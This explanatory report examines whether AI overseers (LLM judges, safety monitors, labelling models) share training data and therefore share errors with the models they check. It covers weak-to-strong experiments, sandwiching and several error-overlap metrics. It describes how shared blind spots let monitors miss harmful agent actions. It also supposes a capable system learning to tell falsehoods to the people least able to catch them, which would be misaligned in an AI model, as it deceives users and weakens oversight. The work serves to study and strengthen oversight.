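# Shared Training Data and Correlated Errors between AI Overseers and the Models They Oversee

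## Why models oversee models, and what could go wrong

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large sample of human writing. Developers now use such models to check other models. One model writes an answer, a summary or code, and a second model grades it, searches it for signs of bad behaviour, or produces labels to train the first. In this report, the *overseer* is the person or model that judges, monitors or labels a model's outputs, and the *overseen model* is the model that produces those outputs or learns from the labels.

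Using one model to oversee another works only to the extent that the overseer notices the other model's mistakes. Most current models were trained on overlapping text, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes, and an overseer is poorly placed to catch a mistake it would make itself.

Researchers studying the future of oversight cannot yet observe people supervising a system more capable than all of them, so they often use a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the system. How much researchers can learn about people from such an experiment depends partly on whether a small model's mistakes resemble a large model's more closely than human mistakes would.

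### What models learn from

Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjust it to better predict each token from the ones before. As its predictions improve, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument. It also learns errors that people often write down, because those errors help it predict text, just as facts do.

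*Fine-tuning* comes afterwards and uses far less data, consisting of examples of good responses and human judgments of which response is better. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes it, people first compare several responses to the same query. Developers then train a *reward model* to predict the results of those comparisons, and finally train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model therefore does most of the scoring.

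The overlap in training data between companies comes largely from pretraining, and much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive has more than 300 billion pages, with Blogspot, Wikipedia and WordPress among the most frequent sites. GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi come from five different developers, but all of them were trained on subsets of Common Crawl, as Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*.

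Newer models are still trained on Common Crawl. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl within a text collection of more than ten trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists it. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, had found 39 of these summaries by August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers named Common Crawl but did not state which version they had used. Outsiders therefore know that the models' training sources overlap but cannot calculate by how much.

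Each developer also filters the raw crawl differently, so the overlap is partial and uneven. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two public Turkish datasets, built by independent teams from the same web snapshots, shared 9.19 billion tokens, while two Arabic datasets shared only 0.41 billion.

Models can also become similar without sharing any web pages, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. OpenAI generated training data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with specialized internal and third-party models. An error in an older model's text can pass into the newer model unless someone filters it out.

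None of this proves that the models fail on the same questions. Two students can read the same textbook and stumble over different chapters.

### What an overseer does

The most familiar job is grading. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human or an answer key. Developers use one when they lack *ground truth*, meaning correct answers known independently of both the overseer and the overseen model, as is the case for essays, advice and most conversation. A judge that misses an error scores the overseen model too highly. A judge may also overrate its own outputs, a tendency called self-preference.

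Overseer models also watch for bad behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists Petri among the automated auditing tools for measuring deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Other monitors follow AI agents while they work. If one of these monitors misses a harmful action, the action goes ahead.

Overseers also supply training labels, and mistakes in these labels last longest because the next model may learn them. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with written principles, a model produces feedback that people would otherwise give. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment.

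The labelling model can be much smaller than the models it helps train. In one experiment from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned from 30% of a set of human preferences, then labelled the rest to train models 14 and 28 times its size. Those larger models averaged 56.6% on the study's measure of preference, against 53.9% for models that learned from human labels. A separate language model assigned these scores, so the larger models were both trained and graded on language models' judgments.

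People hand these jobs to models for practical reasons. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or work outside the reviewer's expertise. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complex code. No human could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

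### Experiments on supervising a more capable system

*Scalable oversight* is the field that studies this difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task requires. A 2016 definition stressed limited human attention rather than limited human ability, and both difficulties are real. Proposed remedies include debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and critique, in which one model points out flaws in another's work. These remedies are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production.

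In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* as a way to test a remedy before the superhuman system exists. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then see whether the less capable group can get expert-quality work out of the model. Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggests translation as one such task. People who are fluent in English but barely know French would train a translation model, and the researchers would compare it with one trained by bilingual people.

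Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task reliably, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then check the result. The researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the cycle, hoping to find a technique that succeeds on the first attempt without expert correction, since no expert could correct a superhuman system.

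Their own first trial was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which overseers of a superhuman system would not be able to do.

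| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

The human averages cover four people per task, because the researchers left out one participant in each group who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert. People and model together beat either alone, so their errors must have been at least partly *complementary*, meaning that they fell on different questions and the people could correct some of the model's mistakes. But the people sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to check them. When their pooled vote on an MMLU question reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

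Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took the human out altogether. Their *weak-to-strong* setup runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the *weak supervisor*. Have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the *strong student*.
3. Fine-tune the same large model, separately, on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

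If the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor, researchers speak of *weak-to-strong generalization*. This can happen because the large model has already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining, so the labels need only draw it out. The usual score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 50%. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 100%.

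Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to train GPT-4. They typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, but usually only about a tenth on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, which is closer to what overseers do.

Recent scores are far higher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) reports that two of the team's human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 97% in five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the weak model stands in for humans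 and the strong model for the far more capable systems that humans may one day have to oversee, so a PGR near 100% is good news about human oversight only if that analogy holds.

### Three pairs of overseer and overseen

Arguments about AI oversight draw on evidence about three different pairs, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In the experiment, *a weak model oversees a strong one*, and the two usually have a lot in common. All the models in the main experiments of Burns and colleagues had the same general architecture and pretraining dataset, and Wen and colleagues took both of theirs from the Qwen family. In today's practice, *the two models are comparable*, as when one company's current model grades another company's model or a copy of itself. The target case is *humans overseeing a superhuman system*, and no one can yet run that experiment. Sandwiching is closer to the target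 in one respect, because real people do the overseeing, but the model they oversee still makes mistakes that experts can recognize.

One question for weak-to-strong and related work is whether a weak model's errors coincide with a strong model's more or less than human errors would coincide with a superhuman system's. Another is whether that difference leads the work to overstate or understate how well human oversight would work.

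How many of a model's mistakes an overseer can catch depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on the overseer's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its overseer would get 30 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the overseer would also be wrong on about 6 of the model's 20 mistakes and could catch the other 14. If their errors are *correlated*, meaning that they fall on the same questions more often than accuracy alone would produce, the overlap might be 15, and the overseer could catch only 5. If an experiment used a model overseer with an overlap of 15, but equally accurate humans would have an overlap of 6, the experiment would underestimate how well humans can oversee the model. If the overlaps were reversed, it would overestimate this. The calculation is harder when the overseer supplies labels, because it also matters whether the student copies the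 errors in them. Burns and colleagues cautioned that weak models may make different types of errors from human supervisors.

Suppose a pet-care article once confused a poisonous garden shrub with a harmless relative, and thousands of web pages now repeat that its leaves are safe for dogs. Vets who treat the poisoned dogs know this is false, but a small model and a large model have both learned from those pages. The large model tells a worried owner that the leaves are harmless, and the small model, acting as judge, approves the answer. If the small model is writing training labels instead, it includes the same false claim in them. Switching to a comparable model from a rival company would not help if that company collected the same pages.

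A human overseer might well do better. Someone who has never owned a dog has no opinion about pale laurel and may call a vet before approving the answer. If so, the experiment with the small model underestimated how well people oversee models.

But suppose the belief had spread by word of mouth among dog owners and hardly appeared online. The small model would not have learned it, so as a judge it might mark the false answer wrong, while people would approve it. A superhuman system trained on people's approval could then learn to repeat the falsehood to those least likely to question it. The experiment would have made human oversight look safer than it is, because its small judge did not share the false belief that people held.

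## How to measure whether two models make the same mistakes

Counting the errors two models share is simple once both have answered the same questions and there is an answer key. Deciding how many shared errors are too many is harder, because even unrelated models will sometimes get the same questions wrong.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 800 right. They are both wrong on 120 questions, and on 72 of those they pick the same wrong option.

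| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 80 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 |

If the errors were unrelated, B would fail on 40 of the 200 questions that A gets wrong, matching its usual error rate of 20%. Both models actually fail on 120, three times as many. Researchers have several ways of turning such counts into a single score, and here the scores range from 0.40 to 0.79.

### Which questions both models get wrong

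The simplest score is *raw agreement*, the share of questions on which the models give the same answer. Here the models agree on 720 + 72 = 792 of 1,000 questions, or 79%. Raw agreement can be computed without an answer key, but it rises with accuracy even if the models share no weakness, because they agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 80% accurate would agree on about 65% of these questions, and at 95% accuracy they would agree on about 90%.

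*Error consistency* allows for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. They record each answer only as right or wrong, however many options there were, and compute the share of questions on which both parties are right or both are wrong:

c_obs = (720 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.84

They then work out what that share would be for two unrelated parties with the same accuracies, p_A and p_B:

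c_exp = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, can measure whether two models make the same mistakes when each answer is marked right or wrong. A score of 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance. A negative score means that they tend to fail on different questions.

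Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency between two equally accurate models as the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap. Suppose models A and B each get 20% of 1,000 questions wrong. If B copies A's result, right or wrong, on 500 questions and works independently on the other 500, error consistency is 0.5. The models share 100 errors on the copied questions and 20 on the others, for a total of 120.

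That reading fails when accuracies differ, as they usually do between an overseer and the model it oversees. Suppose the overseen model gets 100 questions wrong, and a weaker overseer gets 300 wrong, including all 100 of those. Error consistency is only 0.41, because the overseer's 200 extra errors count as disagreement. If either one makes no errors, the score is 0 however many the other makes. The share of the overseen model's errors that the overseer also makes is therefore worth reporting for oversight. It is 100% here and 60% in the worked example.

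Small samples also make the score unreliable. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. The interval for the worked example runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.57, but with 100 questions in the same proportions it would run from about 0.29 to 0.71.

The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, with a one for each error. Writing e_A and e_B for the two error rates:

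phi = (share both wrong − e_A × e_B) / √[e_A(1 − e_A) × e_B(1 − e_B)] = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.50

Phi and error consistency are equal when the two models are equally accurate and close when their accuracies are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.206 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for ten LLM judges. The gap is larger for the weaker overseer above, where phi is 0.51 and error consistency is 0.41. Researchers use phi to calculate the effective number of judges in a panel.

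### Which wrong answer they give

Error consistency and phi would both stay at 0.50 even if models A and B had never chosen the same wrong option. Whether two models choose the same wrong option matters for a judge, because a judge that wrongly believes the answer is option C can still reject an incorrect answer of option B, but it will approve an incorrect answer of option C.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models' wrong answers match, among only the questions that both get wrong. In the worked example, the answers match on 72 of the 120 questions both models get wrong, or 60%. If each model chose at random among the three wrong options, the figure would be 33%. With k options, the chance rate is 1/(k − 1). Kim and colleagues calculated an average chance rate of 12.7% for a benchmark whose questions had three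 to ten options.

This measure leaves out how often the models fail together. Two models with only ten joint errors, six of them matching, would also score 60%. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, uses the same matches but reports a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which they exceed chance. The worked example gives a z-score of 6.2, and the pair with ten joint errors gives 1.8. But a z-score also grows with the size of the test. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions of joint errors and matches, the worked example's z-score would rise to 19.6, although the models would be no more alike. A large z-score is therefore strong evidence that the models are similar to some degree, but a poor measure of how similar they are.

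Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of overlap in *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency but counts a match only when the models give the same answer. It can also use the probability that each model assigns to every option:

c_obs = average over questions of the sum, over options, of p_A(option) × p_B(option)

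c_exp = p̄_A × p̄_B + (1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here p̄_A is the average probability that A gives to the correct option. The first term of c_exp is the chance that two unrelated models are both right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same option, if each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

When researchers have only the final answers, they give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. For the worked example, c_obs is then the raw agreement of 0.792:

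c_exp = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653

CAPA = (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.40

CAPA would be 0.54 if A and B had matched on all 120 joint errors and 0.19 if they had matched on none. When questions have only two options, two wrong answers always match, so CAPA calculated this way is the same as error consistency.

Comparing probabilities rather than final answers helps when models are close to undecided. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their final answers differ, though their probabilities are nearly identical. But using probabilities makes CAPA depend on confidence as well as on errors. For example, a model that always puts 80% on its preferred option of two and is right half the time scores only 0.36 when compared with an exact copy of itself. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the score never quite reaches 1 and do not consider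 this a problem. But it could be a problem when they compare weaker with stronger models, since more confident models could score higher without sharing more errors. They report that their main trends also appear under other measures.

### Cases that fool the measures

Goel and colleagues criticize error consistency because, they say, it gives a perfect score of 1 to two models that are always wrong, in different ways. The formula actually gives zero divided by zero in that case, but their point holds if both models get the same 10 questions right and the other 990 wrong, never choosing the same wrong option. Error consistency and phi are then exactly 1, while agreement on wrong answers is 0% and CAPA is −0.47. The first two scores correctly show that the models fail on the same questions, but they don't mean that one model would accept the other's answers.

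Other cases are harder to correct because the problem is in the questions or the labels. The table starts with two models that are each 80% accurate and have unrelated errors, then adds one complication at a time. The last row repeats the worked example.

| 1,000 questions | Raw agreement | Error consistency and phi | Same wrong answer | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 65% | 0.00 | 33% | 0.00 |
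| Answer key wrong on 20 | 65% | 0.07 | 55% | 0.08 |
| One tempting wrong option | 68% | 0.00 | 90% | 0.07 |
| 200 very hard questions | 77% | 0.56 | 33% | 0.35 |
| Worked example | 79% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 |

**Wrong answer keys.** In the second row, the key is wrong on 20 questions that both models answered correctly. Each of those questions looks like a joint error with a matching answer. Agreement on wrong answers changes most because unrelated models have few real joint errors, so 20 false ones shift the ratio a lot. The problem also grows as models improve, since faulty keys then account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

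This happens on real benchmarks. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions, and found seven questions on which at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Correcting the answer key wherever the models agree against it would also erase real shared errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of the questions in MMStar, an image test, three models' usable answers all matched each other but not the key. The study calls these questions only candidates for correction. When two of its models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled answers between questions.

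*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, shows how correcting labels by model consensus could fail. An audit had found 52 real papers mislabeled as fabrications. When three language models rated the entries, their majority vote was right on only 33% of these papers, though it was right on 98% of 80 actual fabrications. Using that vote to set the labels would have restored most of the errors that the audit removed.

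*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to look for questions that models get "wrong" more often as they become more capable. This is a better signal than a simple majority, but a misconception that only capable models have picked up would produce the same pattern, so someone still has to check the flagged answers against a source other than the models.

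**Tempting wrong options.** The chance rate of 33% assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but test writers usually try to make at least one plausible. In the table's third row, the models fail together on 40 questions, as chance predicts, but choose the same wrong option on 36 of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar figure from a real test. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive.

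Two models may choose the same wrong option partly because they favor the same letters. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D only about 15% of the time, even when the options were shuffled. Models that share such a preference would match on more than the 33% of joint errors expected by chance. To test for this, Ding took the letters each model chose when wrong and shuffled them between questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had matched on 10 of 15 joint errors (67%), compared with 31% in the shuffled data. Letter preferences therefore explained little of this overlap, though 15 questions is a small sample.

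Shuffling the answer letters cannot remove a model's tendency to favour a particular option on a particular question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to estimate this tendency by sampling a single model many times and testing how much of the agreement among its wrong answers they could reproduce under different assumptions. For GPT-4.1, assuming that wrong answers were spread evenly over the options reproduced 34–55% of the agreement. Assuming that each question had its own common wrong answers, estimated from other runs, reproduced 81–93% on a multiple-choice science test and 59–78% on open-ended mathematics problems. Comparisons between different models also need a baseline that accounts for each question's common wrong answers.

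But researchers can also correct too much. In the earlier example of the poisonous shrub, models tend to answer "safe for dogs" because they learned from the same mistaken pages. A baseline that adjusted for each question's most popular wrong answer would remove this shared error from the measurement, even though an overseer needs to catch it. Zhang and colleagues say their method cannot determine whether shared training bias created the preferences for particular wrong answers. Asking people the same questions would help, since a wrong answer that people and models choose equally often is weaker evidence of a fault peculiar to models.

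Two models can share many errors because some questions are hard for both. In the fourth row, each model has a 5% chance of missing any of 800 easy questions and an 80% chance of missing any of 200 hard ones. Within each group, the models fail independently. They still share about 130 errors, more than in the worked example, because most of their errors fall among the same 200 questions. Error consistency and phi cannot distinguish this from a shared misconception. Agreement on wrong answers stays at 33%, so it is a useful second check.

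*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 judges on three sets of language questions. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 questions respectively, when far fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The study concludes that the errors are not independent, but notes that differences in difficulty between questions could be enough to explain the result.

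A common correction is to compare questions of similar difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) sorted questions into three groups by how much human labellers disagreed about them. It estimated each judge's error pattern within each group, simulated judges who voted independently with those patterns, and counted only the dependence among the real judges that exceeded the dependence in the simulation. Three groups are rather coarse, so questions within each group will still differ somewhat in difficulty. But human disagreement is a safer measure of difficulty than how often models fail. Measuring by model failures would have counted every blind spot that models share as a hard question, and the correction would have removed it.

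**Noisy raters.** A tired reviewer may miss an error that they would catch the next day. This inconsistency pulls any correlation between the reviewer's errors and a model's towards zero, whichever chance-adjusted measure is used.

The standard remedy starts by measuring how well raters agree among themselves. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's scores for street images with people's average ratings of how safe the streets looked, and found a correlation of 0.262. The researchers then split the raters at random into two halves, whose average ratings correlated at only 0.356. From that figure they estimated the reliability of the full group:

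reliability = 2 × 0.356 / (1 + 0.356) = 0.525

The square root of this, about 0.72, is the highest correlation expected from a perfect predictor when ratings are this noisy. Dividing 0.262 by 0.72 gives about 0.36, close to the study's corrected figure of 0.355.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between human and model overseers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a phi of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between models and people, using the most common answer of three human raters. Three raters are less noisy than one, but if their combined reliability were about 0.47 and the models were perfectly consistent, noise in the human answers would explain the whole gap. Whether to correct for this noise depends on the purpose. The uncorrected figure describes reviewers' actual performance, including random slips, while the corrected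 one better indicates whether people and models find the same things difficult.

A low correlation is not always caused by noise. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between how hard each summary was for people to judge and how hard it was for language models. Removing the raters whose scores fitted the statistical model poorly lowered the correlation to 0.22, whereas it should have risen if noise from those raters had been keeping it low. Ordinary inconsistency among the remaining raters could still have reduced it.

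When human ratings serve as the answer key, noise in them has the opposite effect and makes the models' errors look more correlated. For a test on résumés, Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. If the human rated a résumé too low, both models appear to have rated it too high. If the human and both models were equally noisy and their errors were unrelated, this method would still give the models an error correlation of 0.50. Human labels may also follow conventions that nobody told the models about. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two kinds of automated judge and listed unstated conventions, rater disagreement and shared training among the possible causes, but could not separate them.

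### Free-text answers and agents

Most of these measures need a fixed list of options, which essays, advice and code do not have. For short free-text answers, Goel and colleagues suggest counting a match when two models produce the same string. Two unrelated models would almost never write the same wrong answer by chance, so the second term of c_exp drops out. If the worked example had used free-text questions, CAPA would be (0.792 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.42.

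The difficulty is deciding which answers are the same. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models gave the same answer, which was marked wrong. On two of them, the answer was correct but formatted differently from the key, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". On another, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity per gram. Exact matching would count such differences as errors, and would miss the shared error when two essays make the same false claim in different words. A language model could compare the meanings instead, but it might make the same mistakes it is supposed to count.

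Shared mistakes are even harder to measure in agents. An agent's early actions determine what it sees later, so two agents given the same task may soon face different choices. There is also no list of wrong actions from which to calculate how often two agents would make the same mistake by chance. Two agents may also fail the same task for unrelated reasons.

Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving people and models the same finished transcripts and asking for a verdict, such as whether the agent's plan was safe. They can then calculate phi as usual. But this measures how closely two *overseers'* errors about an agent match, not whether an overseer would have made the agent's own mistake. Comparing verdicts also ignores the reasons for them. If two reviewers call a plan unsafe, one because it deletes a file and the other because it sends an email, they count as agreeing, even if only one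 of those actions was harmful.

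## How often language models share errors, and whether shared data is the cause

Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of hundreds of language models on two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than they would have by guessing.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
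|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Models match by chance more often on HELM, because its questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten. On a scale where 0% is the rate expected by chance and 100% is always matching, the averages are 34% and 40%, so the gap between the leaderboards is smaller than in the raw figures.

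Some pairs of models make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other with image input added, gave the same wrong answer less often, 97% of the time. A developer who picks an overseer from another company therefore can't be sure that the underlying model is different.

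Agreement also varies a lot from question to question. Bradley found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models missed. If the models had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from there to 100%. An overseer has a better chance of rejecting a wrong answer on questions where the models' wrong answers differ.

### Failures that no model escapes

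*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested much newer models. Its 67 models came from 21 developers and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many small open models. On 330 competition mathematics problems without answer options, all 67 models failed the same 17 (5.2%). Chen had predicted a rate of 2.3% based on how often each pair of models failed together. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few faulty answer keys would narrow the gap between the observed and predicted rates.

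Pairwise figures can miss failures shared by a larger group, because they don't determine how often all its models fail together. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. Model A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4. Each pair shares one failure, and all three models fail on question 1. Now suppose that C misses 2 and 3 instead. Each pair still shares exactly one failure, but the three models never all miss the same question. As an overseer, C could catch the error that A and B share on question 1 only in the second case.

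*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an obscure subject. Four models answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of each of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If the models were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each would have to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many unanimous errors, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

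### Errors in forecasting

Forecasts allow a different test because later events determine the answers, not a test writer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already-decided questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast and correlated the errors between models. The correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82.

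Some models may have learned the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models were extremely confident and right, but removing those questions left the average correlation almost unchanged at 0.78.

These correlations are less alarming than they look, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster's estimate turns out too low. Suppose that two forecasters rely on separate evidence, that their probabilities are well calibrated (events they rate at 70% happen 70% of the time), and that half the questions resolve as yes. The correlation between their errors then works out as

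error correlation = average squared error / 0.25

The three models' average squared errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.18, so the errors of unrelated forecasters of the same quality would already have a correlation of about 0.7. This baseline is rough because the models were not perfectly calibrated, but it accounts for most of the correlation Spiro found. Spiro also cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from other research. The comparison is fair only if the questions and scoring were similar.

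All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

### Whether better models share more errors

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic of a pair of models was associated with matching errors, holding the others fixed. On HELM, accuracy had the strongest association. Two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong. That figure would be about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% if both were one standard deviation less accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, having the same developer added 7 points, having the same base architecture added 8, and raising both models' accuracy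 by one standard deviation added 5.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend using CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 openly available models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models had more similar errors on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the reasoning tasks. It also appeared when they used error consistency or counted only final answers, but a measure of distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend.

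Comparing only models from different developers does not exclude every pair of related models. For example, the list of 130 models includes Nvidia's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron and models from Mistral. But a few such cases are unlikely to produce a trend across the whole list.

A more serious objection is that weak models miss all sorts of questions, while strong models miss mainly the hardest ones and those with a faulty answer key. Strong models' errors would therefore overlap more even if the models themselves were no more alike than weak ones.

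Goel and colleagues tested whether models' similarity depends on question difficulty. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found almost the same average similarity at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest. A shift towards harder questions therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the trend. But these averages combine weak and strong models, so a more direct test would compare the similarity among strong models with that among weak models on equally difficult questions.

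*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) cites an audit of ten widely used test sets that found an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in their answer keys were wrong. The table below applies that rate to four-option questions and two models whose real errors are unrelated.

| True accuracy of both models | Same wrong answer, as marked | CAPA |
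|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.21 |

The faulty answer keys hardly matter when models are 50% accurate, but at 90% accuracy they make two unrelated models look more alike than the average HELM pair. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models that Goel and colleagues studied, answered only 51% of a set of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so faulty keys probably did not cause the trend they found. The same trend would mean much less on tests that current models have nearly mastered, unless someone had checked the keys.

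Newer models may be an exception to the capability trend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored several models on 62 tasks. The weaker models' scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true correlation between those two could be as high as about 0.36, and one pair is weak evidence against a pattern found among 130 models. The trend is well supported for open models up to early 2025 but uncertain for the strongest models of late 2026.

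### Why independently built systems still fail together

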